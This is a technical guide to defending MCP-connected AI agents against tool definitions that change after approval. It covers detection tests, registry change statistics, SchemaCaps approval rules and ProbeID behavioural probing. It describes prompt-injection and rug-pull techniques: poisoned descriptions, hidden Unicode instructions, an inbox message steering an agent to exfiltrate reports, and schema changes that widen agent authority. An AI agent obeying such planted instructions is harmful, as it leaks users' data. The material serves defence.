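1. Connect the client to the server, with automatic approval turned off. Ask the agent to call `hello_world`, and save the approval if the client offers this. Call the tool again to confirm that the client no longer asks.
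2. Ask the agent to call `trigger_refresh`, then look in the log for a new `tools/list` request. If the client uses the July 2026 version of the protocol, the log should also contain an earlier `subscriptions/listen` request with `toolsListChanged: true`.
3. Ask the agent to call `hello_world` and then `hello_again`. Note any warning or request for approval.
4. Close the client and change "Version 1" to "Version 3" in the server's code. Restart the client and call `hello_world`. The client now meets a changed description without having received a notification.
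5. Close the client again and add an optional argument to `hello_world`, but leave the description alone. Restart the client and call the tool once more.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| No new `tools/list` request in step 2, and `hello_again` appears only after another call to `trigger_refresh` and a reconnection that leaves the server running | The client ignores the notification |
| `hello_again` becomes available in step 3 without any warning | The client accepts new tools unchecked, though it may still ask before the first call |
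| `hello_world` runs in steps 3 and 4 without a new question | The saved approval survives a changed description |
| The client asks again in step 4 but not in step 5 | It compares descriptions but not input schemas |
| The client asks again in both steps and shows the difference | It compares the definition with the approved copy |

Steps 4 and 5 matter most for security, because a hostile server can always leave out the notification. If a client asks for approval before every call, its prompt in step 4 may be the same one it showed in step 1. The prompt is evidence that the client detected the change only if it mentions the change. After the test, the reader should remove the server and delete its saved approvals, because another server with the same name could inherit them.

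## Deciding how often to check again

A client or gateway can compare tool definitions in milliseconds, so it can do this every time it receives a tool list. Reading a changed definition, inspecting new code or repeating a full review takes a person's time, so an organisation has to decide how often to do these. Several 2026 studies measured how often servers change. Their figures help estimate the workload and how long a change could go unnoticed, but most describe registry entries or published packages, and none is a monthly rate for changes to live tool lists.

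### The registry census

Kraishan's census of the public MCP registry, dated September 2026, includes 8,900 servers that had published more than one version. Kraishan compared each version's description, packages and remote addresses with those of the next version, for 37,160 comparisons in all. At least one of the three had changed for 4,547 servers, or 51.1%.

| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
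|---|---|---|
| Description reworded | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% |
| Different suggested program for running the package | 311 | 3.5% |
| Different method of connection | 84 | 0.9% |
| Package moved to another package registry | 13 | 0.1% |

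Kraishan calls a change silent if the identifiers stay the same while the meaning or the destination changes. By this definition, 40.6% of the 8,900 servers changed silently at least once. Most of these changes were probably less alarming than the term sounds, because any rewording of the description counts, even a corrected typo, and the registry limits descriptions to 100 characters.

The 51.1% also excludes the majority of servers, which have published only one version and so have no recorded change. In an independent count of the registry, Lane (2026) found that 59.5% of 20,359 servers had published only once (*MCP Wrote Itself the Deprecation Policy It Has Not Written for You*). Servers with a recorded change make up about 21% of all 21,643 servers in Kraishan's census.

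Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day. The count apparently starts when the publisher first lists the server, which may be months before a particular user installs it, so Kraishan goes too far in concluding that a typical review at installation describes a server that had already changed the same day. Three-quarters of the first changes came within a week, so a reviewer who waits a week or two after a server's first publication would avoid many of them.

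### Why the registry cannot show changed tools

Because the registry doesn't store tool definitions, the operator of a remote server can rewrite every tool while the registry entry stays the same. A new version number shows only that the publisher released something. As Lane points out, the number applies to the whole server, and a publisher can mark a server as deprecated but not an individual tool.

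Some private registries store tool definitions. AWS, for example, offers companies a registry that can connect to a server and extract its definitions. Synchronising updates the stored record, so an organisation that uses this service should keep its approved copy somewhere else.

### The 370 moved addresses

Registry data can show that a server has kept its name while its traffic now goes to a different host. That is the closest the data can come to showing a rug pull, but a publisher who changes hosting companies leaves the same record. Kraishan did not contact any of the servers, does not claim that the moves were malicious, and thinks most were routine.

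The registry's naming rules also make it less likely that a stranger moved an address. Every server name belongs to a GitHub account or a verified web domain, which the stranger would have had to take over first. A dishonest publisher could still have moved its own server's address at any time.

A client that stored the old address at installation would presumably keep using it, while a client that looks up the name again would follow the move. Both cases need attention, since someone else could later take over an address that the publisher has abandoned. When the host changes, an organisation should therefore repeat the publisher check and ask the publisher through a known channel whether the move is genuine.

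### Silent changes and serious flaws

Kraishan also found that, among the 6,699 servers with several versions and available source code, those with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a serious security finding. Odds are the chance of a finding divided by the chance of none, so this does not mean that these servers were 2.96 times as likely to have one. For example, if 8% of the servers without silent changes had a serious finding, about 20% of those with silent changes would have one.

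The link is very unlikely to be chance (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42), but its cause is less clear. Kraishan suggests that silent changes and security flaws both reflect careless development. Project size and age could also contribute, and the ratio does not adjust for either. Larger and older projects had more serious findings, and older projects have had more time to change.

We can infer even less about rug pulls from a history of silent changes. Most of the serious findings concerned servers that anyone on the network could use without logging in, and the census found no overt tool poisoning. Checking for past silent changes takes little effort, and finding them is a reason to look at a server's code sooner, but they are not evidence of bad intent.

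### The 89-day study

The census adds up changes over as much as a year, so it is a poor basis for choosing an interval. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) provides a better one, using 120 reconstructed snapshots of the same registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026, when it grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers. Together, the snapshots contain 19,099 servers. For each server, Bharti computed one hash of the whole registry record and another of the description alone.

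| Period | Records that changed | Descriptions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 11.9% | 3.3% |
| 60 days | 16.3% | 5.5% |
| 89 days | 19.1% | 6.9% |

The 30-day figure for records is the most reliable. Three separate groups of servers, followed over non-overlapping periods, gave 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%. The 89-day figures come from a few heavily overlapping groups in the early, smaller registry.

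It would be easy to get a much higher number from the same data. On a median day, 1.47% of records changed. If each day's changes fell on a random selection of servers, the share changed after 30 days would be

```
1 − (1 − 0.0147)^30 ≈ 36%
```

This is three times the measured share, because the same servers change repeatedly. Among servers with enough observations, 75% never changed during the study, while the 5% that changed most often accounted for 61% of all changes. New servers also changed more often. In one group that Bharti could follow from arrival, the rate fell from 20 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 7 in the tenth.

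### Why past changes are a poor guide

Because changes are so concentrated, an organisation might save effort by first rechecking the servers that have changed before. Bharti tested this by ranking servers by their changes up to a cut-off date, then counting how many of the servers that changed later were in the top 5%. For two cut-off dates, the top 5% included 26% and 29% of the known servers whose records later changed, but only 19% and 21% of those whose descriptions later changed.

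A server's past changes help predict future ones. A server whose description changed in the first half of the study had a 13.8% chance of another change in the second half, compared with 2.8% for the rest. But very few servers have such a history. If 50 of 1,000 servers had changed their descriptions before, then at those rates about seven of them would change again, along with about 27 of the other 950. Someone who checked only the 50 would miss about four-fifths of the changes.

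The ranking also can't include servers that arrive after the cut-off date, and these made up roughly half of the servers that later changed. When they are included in the total, the top 5% of the ranking covered only about 9% to 12% of the servers with changed descriptions.

Bharti recommends comparing hashes so that any changed description triggers a new check, and also rechecking the whole registry at regular intervals. For 19,000 servers, a weekly recheck means about 2,700 checks a day, and a monthly one about 630. An organisation with a few dozen servers can compare all of them automatically and use past changes to decide which server a person should examine first.

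### Tools from first version to latest

Registry entries may change much less than the tools behind them. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) installed 9,273 versions of 515 servers from the npm package registry and compared their tools. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in the original release and removed another 22.1%. The most common changes in these packages were reworded tool descriptions and new tools. Remote servers on the hosting platform Smithery more often had reworded or additional arguments.

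This figure doesn't cover a fixed period of time. The servers averaged 18 versions each, which one developer may release in a month and another in a year. The sample also excludes packages the researchers could not get to run. The figure shows that a server's tools will often change after someone approves its first version, but not how soon.

These changes can make agents perform worse even when nobody means harm. Liu and colleagues used a language model to make similar changes to 123 servers and gave agents the same tasks as before. Task completion scores fell by 13.7% with GPT-5.4 and 14.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models may adapt better, but an organisation could also notice an unreviewed change because its agent starts making mistakes.

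### Four percentages that measure different things

| Study | What could change | What counted as a change | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Servers with several registry versions | A different description, package or remote address | Up to a year | 51.1% of servers |
| Bharti | Servers in the registry at the start of each period | Any difference in the registry record | 30 days | 11.9% of servers |
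| Bharti | The same servers | A different description | 30 days | 3.3% of servers |
| Liu and colleagues | Tools in a server's first release | A modified or withdrawn tool | First version to latest | 54.6% of tools |

The 51.1% is a share of servers and the 54.6% is a share of tools, so their similarity is a coincidence. A server with 20 tools can contribute 20 changes to the second figure but only one to the first. Kraishan and Bharti use "description" to mean the short text that introduces a server in the registry, while Liu and colleagues use it to mean the text the model reads about each tool.

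These figures don't measure how often attacks happen, and they leave out changes in a tool's behaviour that don't alter its definition or registry entry.

### An example with 50 servers

Suppose an organisation has approved 50 servers from the public registry and wants to know what a month of checking will involve. The calculation uses Bharti's 30-day rate and assumes that the 50 servers are typical of the registry, that they change independently and at random times, and that a check detects any change still in place.

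The organisation should then expect about six servers (50 × 0.119) to have a changed record in a month. With random variation alone, the number would fall between two and ten in about 95% of months. Only one or two servers would have a new description. There would be more separate changes, around 22 at the median daily rate, because a few servers would change several times.

| | Daily check | Weekly check |
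|---|---|---|
| Average time a change stays unseen | 12 hours | 3.5 days |
| Longest time a lasting change stays unseen | 24 hours | 7 days |
| Total unseen time for one change on each of six servers | 3 days | 21 days |
| Average calls to a changed server before discovery, at 20 calls a day | 10 | 70 |
| Chance of noticing a change that lasts only six hours | 25% | 4% |

An automatic daily comparison takes almost no effort. Weekly checks would save the reviewer some work by combining several changes to one server into a single difference to read, but the reviewer can also batch harmless changes found by daily checks and read them once a week, while the client withholds the affected tools.

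The weakest assumption is that tool definitions change as often as registry records. The true rate for the organisation's tools could be several times higher, and Liu and colleagues note that companies usually update their servers more often. After two or three months, the organisation should replace the 11.9% with the rate from its own logs. A higher rate would mean more changes to review, but the average delay before a change is found would stay the same because it depends only on the interval between checks.

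### What to check on each occasion

As the last row of the example shows, the main weakness of any schedule is that an attacker who shows a poisoned description for only a few hours will probably escape a weekly check and may well escape a daily one. A client that compares every list before the model reads it has no such gap, and it checks the definitions that its own user receives.

Checking tool definitions at every listing can still miss changes in a server's code. According to *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026), the same call can have different security effects in different releases of a server, even when the definitions match. Its examples include two releases of the official reference server for the version-control program Git.

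For a local server, the answer is to pin the package version and review each update before installing it. Ameur and colleagues found 1,197 changed input schemas across 565 updates, which suggests that most of the review work will come from a few packages. A tool's behaviour can still change when its version is pinned. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that 7 of 59 tools gave different responses within eleven weeks although their package versions had not changed.

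A reasonable plan combines all three kinds of check. The intervals below are judgement calls, and an organisation whose agents handle payments or medical records may want shorter ones.

| When | What to check | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every time the client receives a tool list | Every definition, against the approved copy | New code behind the same definition |
| Before every update of a local server | The new code, libraries and definitions | Changes in outside services that the server uses |
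| Every day | Each remote server's definitions, fetched through an ordinary staff account, and its registry version and address | Changes that last less than a day, or that only some users receive |
| Every three months, and two weeks after adding a server | The full review, including the publisher and the scanner results | Anything that the first review could not detect either |

The daily check matters most for remote servers that nobody has used recently, because no client is fetching their tool lists. The registry part of the check is simple to automate because the Model Context Protocol requires a new version string for every publication. A program can store the last string and raise an alert when it changes.

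Scheduled checks can also fail without anyone noticing. Of the 1,869 remote servers that Liu and colleagues tested weekly, 72.7% worked in the first week and only 52.0% in the twelfth. A checking program should therefore record a failed connection as "unknown" and keep the date of the last successful comparison, so that a server unreachable for a month does not appear unchanged.

The program may also be reading an old copy. Bharti, who runs a commercial scanner, found that 747 of its 18,543 stored verdicts, or 4%, applied to descriptions that publishers had since replaced. About half of these verdicts were out of date from the start because the scanner had read an old snapshot of the registry. The scanner no longer issues verdicts from snapshots more than 24 hours old.

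## Deciding which changes need a new approval

Once a client detects that a tool's definition has changed, it has to decide whether to ask for a new approval. If it asks too rarely, a tool can gain power unnoticed, but asking too often leads people to approve changes without reading them.

### A new argument in Desktop Commander

In version 0.1.34 of Desktop Commander, the tool `execute_command` accepted a command and a time limit, and rejected any other argument. Version 0.1.35 added an argument called `shell`, which accepted any text. The release notes, Desktop Commander's *wonderwhy-er/DesktopCommanderMCP v0.1.35*, present it as a convenience that lets Windows users, for example, switch between PowerShell and Command Prompt.

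Every call that worked before the update still worked after it. But suppose a user had approved the tool together with a rule that blocks `rm`, which deletes files in shells such as bash. After the update, the agent could choose Command Prompt, where the equivalent command is `del`, and the rule would not block it.

The same release also began blocking dangerous commands by default, so the developers were not ignoring security. But Desktop Commander's security policy describes the server's restrictions as guardrails for the model, not hardened boundaries, and recommends running the server in an isolated container if security matters.

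### Four rules for asking

A client can follow one of four rules when a definition changes:

- **Accept everything.** The old approval covers the new definition. Most of the products in the survey by Ameur and colleagues work this way by default.
- **Ask if old calls would break.** Developers call a change backward compatible if every call that was valid before is still valid. Under this rule, the client asks only about incompatible changes.
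- **Ask about every change.** This is pinning, applied either to the whole definition or to the input schema alone.
- **Ask if the agent gains power.** SchemaCaps, the system that Ameur and colleagues designed, follows this rule.

The table applies the rules to `find_invoice`, which originally accepts only an invoice number, as text. "Pinning" here covers the whole definition.

| Change to `find_invoice` | Accept everything | Compatibility | Pinning | SchemaCaps |
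|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description reworded | No question | No question | Asks | No question |
| Optional `copyTo` added, for an email address | No question | No question | Asks | Asks |
| Optional `language` added | No question | No question | Asks | Asks, unless the client has marked `language` as harmless |
| `number` limited to nine characters | No question | Asks | Asks | No question |
| `readOnlyHint` changed to false | No question | No question | Asks | Asks |
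| New code sends invoices to a competitor | No question | No question | No question | No question |

Compatibility is a poor guide to security. A client that asked for a new approval only when a change broke compatibility would accept `copyTo`, which could send invoices to a stranger, but would ask about the nine-character limit, which only restricts the agent.

### Arguments that carry authority

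Ameur and colleagues call an argument authority-bearing if its value can change what the tool acts on, where data goes, whose account the tool uses, or how the action runs. The arguments `shell` and `copyTo` are authority-bearing, but search filters, page numbers and the text of a message are not.

A malicious server could give an argument a misleadingly innocent name, so SchemaCaps takes no labels from the server. The client can keep its own list of harmless arguments, and SchemaCaps treats every argument missing from that list as authority-bearing. By default there is no list and SchemaCaps treats all arguments this way, which the researchers call label-free mode.

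SchemaCaps also has to deal with arguments that a call leaves out. It gives each argument an "effective value":

1. If the call includes the argument, the effective value is the value in the call.
2. If the call omits it and the input schema declares a default, the effective value is that default.
3. If there is no declared default, the effective value is ⊥, which means that the server decides.

Suppose `find_invoice` also had an optional `region` argument with the default "EU", and an update removed the argument. A call without `region` used to mean "EU", but now the server can choose any region, so the effective value has changed from "EU" to ⊥. The change still looks like a simple restriction, because every call that the new schema accepts was already valid under the old one.

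### Non-amplification

A change is non-amplifying if it gives the agent no new authority. Let S be the approved input schema and S′ the new one, and let [S] be the set of all calls that S accepts. K is the set of authority-bearing arguments. It also includes an entry for each object in the schema, which represents any fields that the object accepts without declaring them. π_K[S] is the set of all combinations of effective values that the members of K can take in those calls. The two conditions are:

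```
Backward compatible:   [S] ⊆ [S′]
Non-amplifying:        π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S]
```

A change is backward compatible if the new schema accepts every call that the old one accepted. It is non-amplifying if the new schema allows no combination of authority-bearing values that the old one didn't. The first condition limits what a change can remove and the second limits what it can add, so a change can meet either, both or neither.

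When an update adds `copyTo` to `find_invoice`, the possible pairs of values for `number` and `copyTo` change as follows:

```
before:  (any text, ⊥)
after:   (any text, ⊥)  or  (any text, any text)
```

The new set contains every pair in the old one, so the change is compatible, but it also contains additional pairs, so the change is amplifying.

The definition refers to combinations because arguments can depend on each other. Ameur and colleagues give the example of a schema that requires either `id` or `full_path`. If an update drops this requirement, a call can omit both and leave the server to choose the target. Checking each argument separately would miss this change, because a call could already omit either one as long as it included the other.

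### How SchemaCaps handles an update

SchemaCaps runs in a proxy between the client and a local server. When a tool's definition changes, it works through these steps:

1. If the server's launch command or reported name has changed, suspend all of its tools.
2. If the client's own list now marks a previously sensitive argument as harmless, suspend the tool.
3. If the server no longer marks the tool as read-only, or newly marks it as destructive or as interacting with the outside world, suspend the tool.
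4. If the input schema is the same, accept the change. Only the description or title is different.
5. If the old schema contains conditions that link arguments, or a reference the program can't resolve, suspend the tool, because checking arguments separately would not be reliable.
6. Check every argument not on the harmless list. Suspend the tool if an argument is new, has become optional, newly accepts the special value `null`, has a different default, or has disappeared although it was required or had a default. Also suspend it if the tool has started to accept undeclared fields, or if the program can't confirm that the old schema allowed all the values the new one does.
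7. Otherwise, accept the new schema and record the decision in a signed log.

The user can approve a suspended tool, refuse it, or approve it with a stricter policy, such as allowing `copyTo` only for company addresses. If a later release removes the added authority, SchemaCaps lifts the suspension automatically.

In step 6, a new argument counts as an increase only if the tool previously rejected undeclared fields. This matters if a malicious developer splits a change across two releases, first making the tool accept undeclared fields and then declaring an email address as one of them. SchemaCaps requests a new approval at the first release.

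### What is proved and what is tested

Ameur and colleagues used Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that if SchemaCaps accepts several changes in a row, the last version allows no authority that the first did not. The proof assumes that each check was correct and that the labels stayed the same. They defend their treatment of effective values and undeclared fields only with informal arguments and tests.

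The individual checks are harder to guarantee, because no program can decide for every pair of schemas whether one allows only what the other does. The researchers used an existing checker, jsonsubschema, which wrongly passed the new schema in 4 of 17 trial cases. For example, it could pass an update that let an on/off setting take either value when the old schema had allowed only one. They corrected this fault and added a random search for counterexamples.

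They also generated 600 schema changes simple enough for the right answer to be calculated exactly. Of these, 330 were amplifying, and the version of SchemaCaps submitted for peer review silently accepted 27 of them. In 24 of those cases, the update had removed a required argument or one with a default, as in the `region` example. The corrected version accepted none of the 330, and none of 333 amplifying changes in a second set. However, the same generator produced both sets, so both may lack the same kinds of change. The tradeoff for safety was that SchemaCaps also requested approval for 46% of the changes that added no authority.

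### Staged attacks

To compare the rules, Ameur and colleagues built a server with two tools, `send_report` and `deploy`. Its inbox contained a malicious message with instructions to send reports to an outside address. Instead of a language model, they used a script that always followed the instructions. This simplification is reasonable because the client's decision depends on the tool definitions and calls, not on how the model chose the calls.

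| Change after approval | Accept everything | Compatibility | Pinning | SchemaCaps, label-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `send_report` can copy in another address | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| `send_report` starts to accept undeclared fields | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| The same change, followed by a release that declares the new field | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
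| `deploy` accepts more than the test environment | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| A harmless `priority` argument is added | No question | No question | Asks | Asks |
| The server's behaviour changes under the same schema | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |

When `priority` was on the client's list of harmless arguments, SchemaCaps accepted that change without asking for a new approval and still blocked the four attacks that changed the schema. The researchers also tested a version that guesses from an argument's name whether it carries authority. It missed the change to `deploy` because the name `env` matched none of its patterns.

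They then replayed six real changes, including the `shell` argument. Among the others, Firecrawl added a web address for sending notifications, and GitLab added a choice of target project. A compatibility rule accepted all six changes automatically, while pinning and SchemaCaps suspended them all.

### How many questions each rule would ask

A rule that blocks attacks may still be unusable if it produces too many questions. Ameur and colleagues estimated the number of questions from 604 releases of 39 local servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. 26 were official reference servers and 13 were popular third-party ones. Each question concerns one changed tool in one update.

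| Rule | Questions in total | Per server | Per official server | Per third-party server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | 2,004 | 51 | 4 | 146 |
| Pin the input schema | 1,197 | 31 | 3 | 85 |
| Compatibility | 617 | 16 | 1 | 46 |
| SchemaCaps, label-free | 645 | 17 | 2 | 47 |

These figures cover 21 months but at most 20 releases of each package, so someone who installed every update would probably face more questions. The figures also leave out 907 newly added tools, which need approval under every rule except accepting everything. Including them raises the average to 75 questions per server for pinning whole definitions and 40 for SchemaCaps, so the relative reduction from using SchemaCaps is much smaller.

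The compatibility rule and SchemaCaps require a new approval for almost the same number of changes, but for different ones. Of the 1,197 changed schemas, 580 were backward compatible, and 412 of those widened what the tool accepts in some way. SchemaCaps requires approval for all 412, and the compatibility rule for none. More than half of the changes that need approval under the compatibility rule are the 333 that only narrowed what a tool accepts.

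Many of SchemaCaps' questions may still be unnecessary. When the researchers judged individual arguments by hand, they confirmed that at least 76 of the compatible changes added or widened an authority-bearing argument. Many of the others probably involved things like filters, although a change that lets a tool accept undeclared fields can be dangerous too. Guessing from argument names would cut the total to 413 questions, but this method found at most 60% of the arguments that people judged authority-bearing. Nobody has measured how many of the questions users would consider worthwhile.

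A client could get results close to those of SchemaCaps with a simpler rule that pins the input schema but accepts any change that only reduces the set of valid calls. This rule would have produced 693 questions. Because it ignores effective values, it would also have silently accepted 22 changes that SchemaCaps flags. SchemaCaps classified seven of those as amplifying and could not classify the other 15. A developer who wants a rule that is easy to check might accept this difference.

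Grouping approval questions could reduce interruptions even more than changing the rule. The 39 servers had 565 updates, or about 14 each. A client that showed all of an update's changed tools on one screen would interrupt the user at most about 14 times per server on average, even if it pinned whole definitions. The user would still have the same changes to read, but many are repetitive. One server for automating mobile phones added the same two arguments to 37 tools, and a reviewer could judge those changes together.

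### Edits to descriptions

SchemaCaps requires fewer new approvals than full pinning, partly because it doesn't check descriptions. In the pilot, it would have silently accepted the 807 edits that affected only a description or title. But the same kind of edit can introduce poisoned instructions. SchemaCaps would not have flagged the new descriptions in the WhatsApp demonstration or in Deadbugz. It presumably also ignores descriptions nested inside the input schema, since they don't affect which values a tool accepts.

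SchemaCaps therefore needs a separate check on text. Asking the user about every edit would add 807 questions to SchemaCaps' own 645, for a total of about 1,450, which would undo most of the reduction in questions. It would be better for the client to keep showing the model the approved description and save the new one for someone to read later. This avoids interrupting the user and ensures that a poisoned description doesn't reach the model before someone has read it.

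The drawback is that the old text may no longer match what the server does, so someone should read the saved edits at least every few days, and more often for tools that can send data or spend money.

The reviewer also needs to see the same text that the model receives. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes how a server can hide instructions in characters that an approval screen may not display. A program that shows changes to a reviewer should mark every invisible character.

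### How people respond to repeated questions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as the point where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Most of the evidence is about approvals of individual actions, which are far more frequent than tool changes, but people may bring the same habits to approving tool changes.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so this doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides stronger evidence. In each session, the text of one permission prompt was changed to show an obviously dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

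These figures may exaggerate the problem. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and Anthropic published the results to support its own automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But other sources describe similar behaviour. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. The study concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. A client should therefore not treat a long record of approvals as a reason to stop asking.

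People also switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Prompts with too little information contributed to 31, some of which also involved automatic approval. For example, a prompt may show a routine command that runs a script, but not what the script does.

One experiment suggests that asking fewer questions does not lead to better answers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested.

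One group was prompted to approve each action. A second group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. But when a prompt concerned an action the user hadn't requested, the second group approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the first group.

The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the group with rules saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask". This excluded the most cautious people, who had chosen "never". However, Yan also found that the group with rules blocked fewer of the unrequested actions overall, by about 20 percentage points. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The experiment took about 11 minutes, so it can't show how people behave after months of prompts.

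A rule that cuts approval questions by two-thirds may achieve little if the remaining ones are hard to judge. A useful question about `find_invoice` would explain that the tool can now email a copy of an invoice to any address, and would let the user keep the tool without the argument that allows this. A question that says only "The definition of `find_invoice` has changed. Approve?" encourages users to approve without thinking.

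### Lessons from browser extensions

Browsers have dealt with a similar problem for years, because extensions update automatically and an update can request more permissions. According to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*, if an update adds a permission that carries a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts the new permission.

Like SchemaCaps, Chrome checks only for an increase in power. Chromium's *Extension Permissions* explains that the browser compares the warnings that permissions produce, not the permissions themselves. Relatively harmless permissions produce no warning. An extension that can already read the user's browsing history can gain access to the list of most visited sites without the user being asked again, because the first permission implies the second.

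Chrome also remembers every permission the user has granted, so if an extension drops a permission in one version and restores it in the next, Chrome does not ask the user again. SchemaCaps compares each schema with the last one it accepted, so it would ask again. This is more cautious, since the tool or its owner may have changed in the meantime, but the user has to answer more questions.

Firefox asks before it installs the update. If the user refuses, the old version stays installed and usable, as Mozilla's *Requesting the right permissions* describes. A client can offer the same choice for a local server by keeping the approved version of the package. With a remote server, the operator has already replaced the code, so the client can only suspend the tool.

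Suspension can cause honest developers to lose users. In *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions*, Maddock describes an update that needed to open two pop-up windows. The only suitable permission also covered the camera, microphone and location. Chrome disabled the extension and asked users to approve the permission. Within days, 50,000 users left, compared with about 700 uninstalls on a normal day. Maddock thought many of those who left had not used the extension for some time. Maddock later made the permission optional, so the extension would request it only when needed.

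The loss of users gave the developer a strong reason to request fewer permissions, so asking can help even when users don't read the prompts carefully. But Mozilla's *Extensions in Firefox 77* (2020) reports that repeated prompts could overwhelm users, and that people who missed or refused one were stuck on old versions. Mozilla responded by letting developers make more permissions optional and request them in context. Developers of agent tools could do something similar by putting a new power, such as emailing invoices, in a separate tool. Users who don't need it could then keep using the old tool without approving the new one.

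Users often can't judge a request for themselves. When Chrome disabled the extension for the password manager 1Password because of a new permission, 1Password published a page telling users that the request was genuine and safe to approve, but a dishonest publisher could write the same thing.

A permission check also misses attacks that use permissions the user has already granted. SecurityWeek describes a Chrome extension whose developer released a clean version in July 2026 and a harmful one about two weeks later. The harmful version added 21 lines to one script, which made the browser open an advertising link after each update. Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* describes extensions that worked normally from 2018 until an update in 2024 let them download and run new code every hour. However, TechRepublic's *Chrome Extension Hijacked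 to Deliver Malware, Steal Crypto Wallets* reports that the malicious update to the QuickLens extension in February 2026 did expand its permissions.

Permission checks protect browser users better than schema checks protect agent users, because the browser enforces its permissions. An extension without camera permission can't switch the camera on. An input schema only limits what the agent can send to the server, so a server can email invoices to a stranger even if its schema doesn't contain `copyTo`.

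### Choosing a rule

For most organisations, pinning whole definitions is the sensible starting point. It covers descriptions as well as schemas, and existing programs can do much of the pinning, whereas SchemaCaps is a research prototype that handles one local server at a time. Pinning also takes little effort for servers that rarely change, judging by the four questions per official server in the pilot.

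Most of the review burden comes from a few busy third-party servers. An organisation can reduce it by updating those servers on a schedule, perhaps monthly, so that reviewers read the changes from several releases together. Urgent security fixes would still need faster treatment. If there are still too many approval requests, the client can automatically accept schema changes that only narrow a tool, while still holding every edited description for approval.

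An administrator can decide on an update once for many colleagues, as with the first review. The administrator should have the authority to refuse the update and keep the old version, because a reviewer who can't refuse has little reason to read closely.

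## Probing a tool to see whether it still behaves the same

A server can change what a tool does without changing the tool's definition. Shen and colleagues point out that a server can load new code while it runs, so the installed package may stay the same too. To detect such a change, a tester can record a trusted tool's responses to a set of valid inputs, send some of those inputs again later, and compare the results.

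*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used a similar comparison to check whether a company's API still serves the language model that customers expect. ProbeID (Chen and colleagues, October 2026) applies the idea to MCP tools.

### How ProbeID works

ProbeID can recheck one installed tool. It can also pick out a trusted tool from several candidates with the same description, which an agent may meet when it searches a public registry. It works in six steps:

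1. **Generate probes.** The program reads the tool's input schema and produces valid inputs, including extreme values, each permitted option, and calls with and without the optional arguments.
2. **Record a reference.** It sends these inputs to the trusted tool and stores them with the responses in a "bank".
3. **Remove details that vary.** It deletes twelve kinds of field, such as timestamps and request IDs, then sorts the remaining fields and rounds numbers to six decimal places.
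4. **Draw a secret sample.** At each later check, it picks inputs from the bank at random and sends them to every candidate.
5. **Measure the distance.** It gives each new response a score between 0 (same as the reference) and 1 (completely different), and averages the scores for each candidate.
6. **Accept or abstain.** It accepts a single tool if the average is below a threshold. With several candidates, it chooses the closest one, unless even that one is too far from the reference or the runner-up is almost as close. In those cases it abstains and leaves the decision to a person or another method.

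Suppose the stored response from `find_invoice` has four fields: the number, the amount, the currency and the due date. If a later response differs only in the amount, one field in four has changed, so the distance is 0.25. A simpler method, exact comparison, scores any difference as 1.

Step 3 can hide real changes, because the deleted fields include any called `date` or `id`. If `find_invoice` returned the invoice date in a field called `date` and started returning wrong dates, ProbeID would not detect the change. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, this made 40 altered tools indistinguishable from the originals. A tester should therefore adapt the list of deleted fields to each tool.

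### How many probes are enough

For a choice between several candidates, Chen and colleagues prove that ProbeID picks a correct tool with probability at least 1 − δ if

```
m > (2/γ²) × ln(2(n + k)/δ)
```

- **m** is the number of probes sent to each candidate.
- **n + k** is the largest possible number of candidates, made up of n registered tools and k imitations.
- **γ**, the margin, is the smallest gap between the average distance of a wrong candidate and that of the right one. If the right tool always repeats its recorded responses, γ = 0.5 means that every imitation has an average distance of at least 0.5.
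- **δ** is the chance of a wrong choice that the tester is willing to accept.

For nine candidates, a margin of 0.5 and a 5% chance of error, the calculation is:

```
2/0.5²        = 8
2 × 9/0.05    = 360
8 × ln(360)   ≈ 47.1
```

The tester therefore needs 48 probes per candidate, or 432 calls in total.

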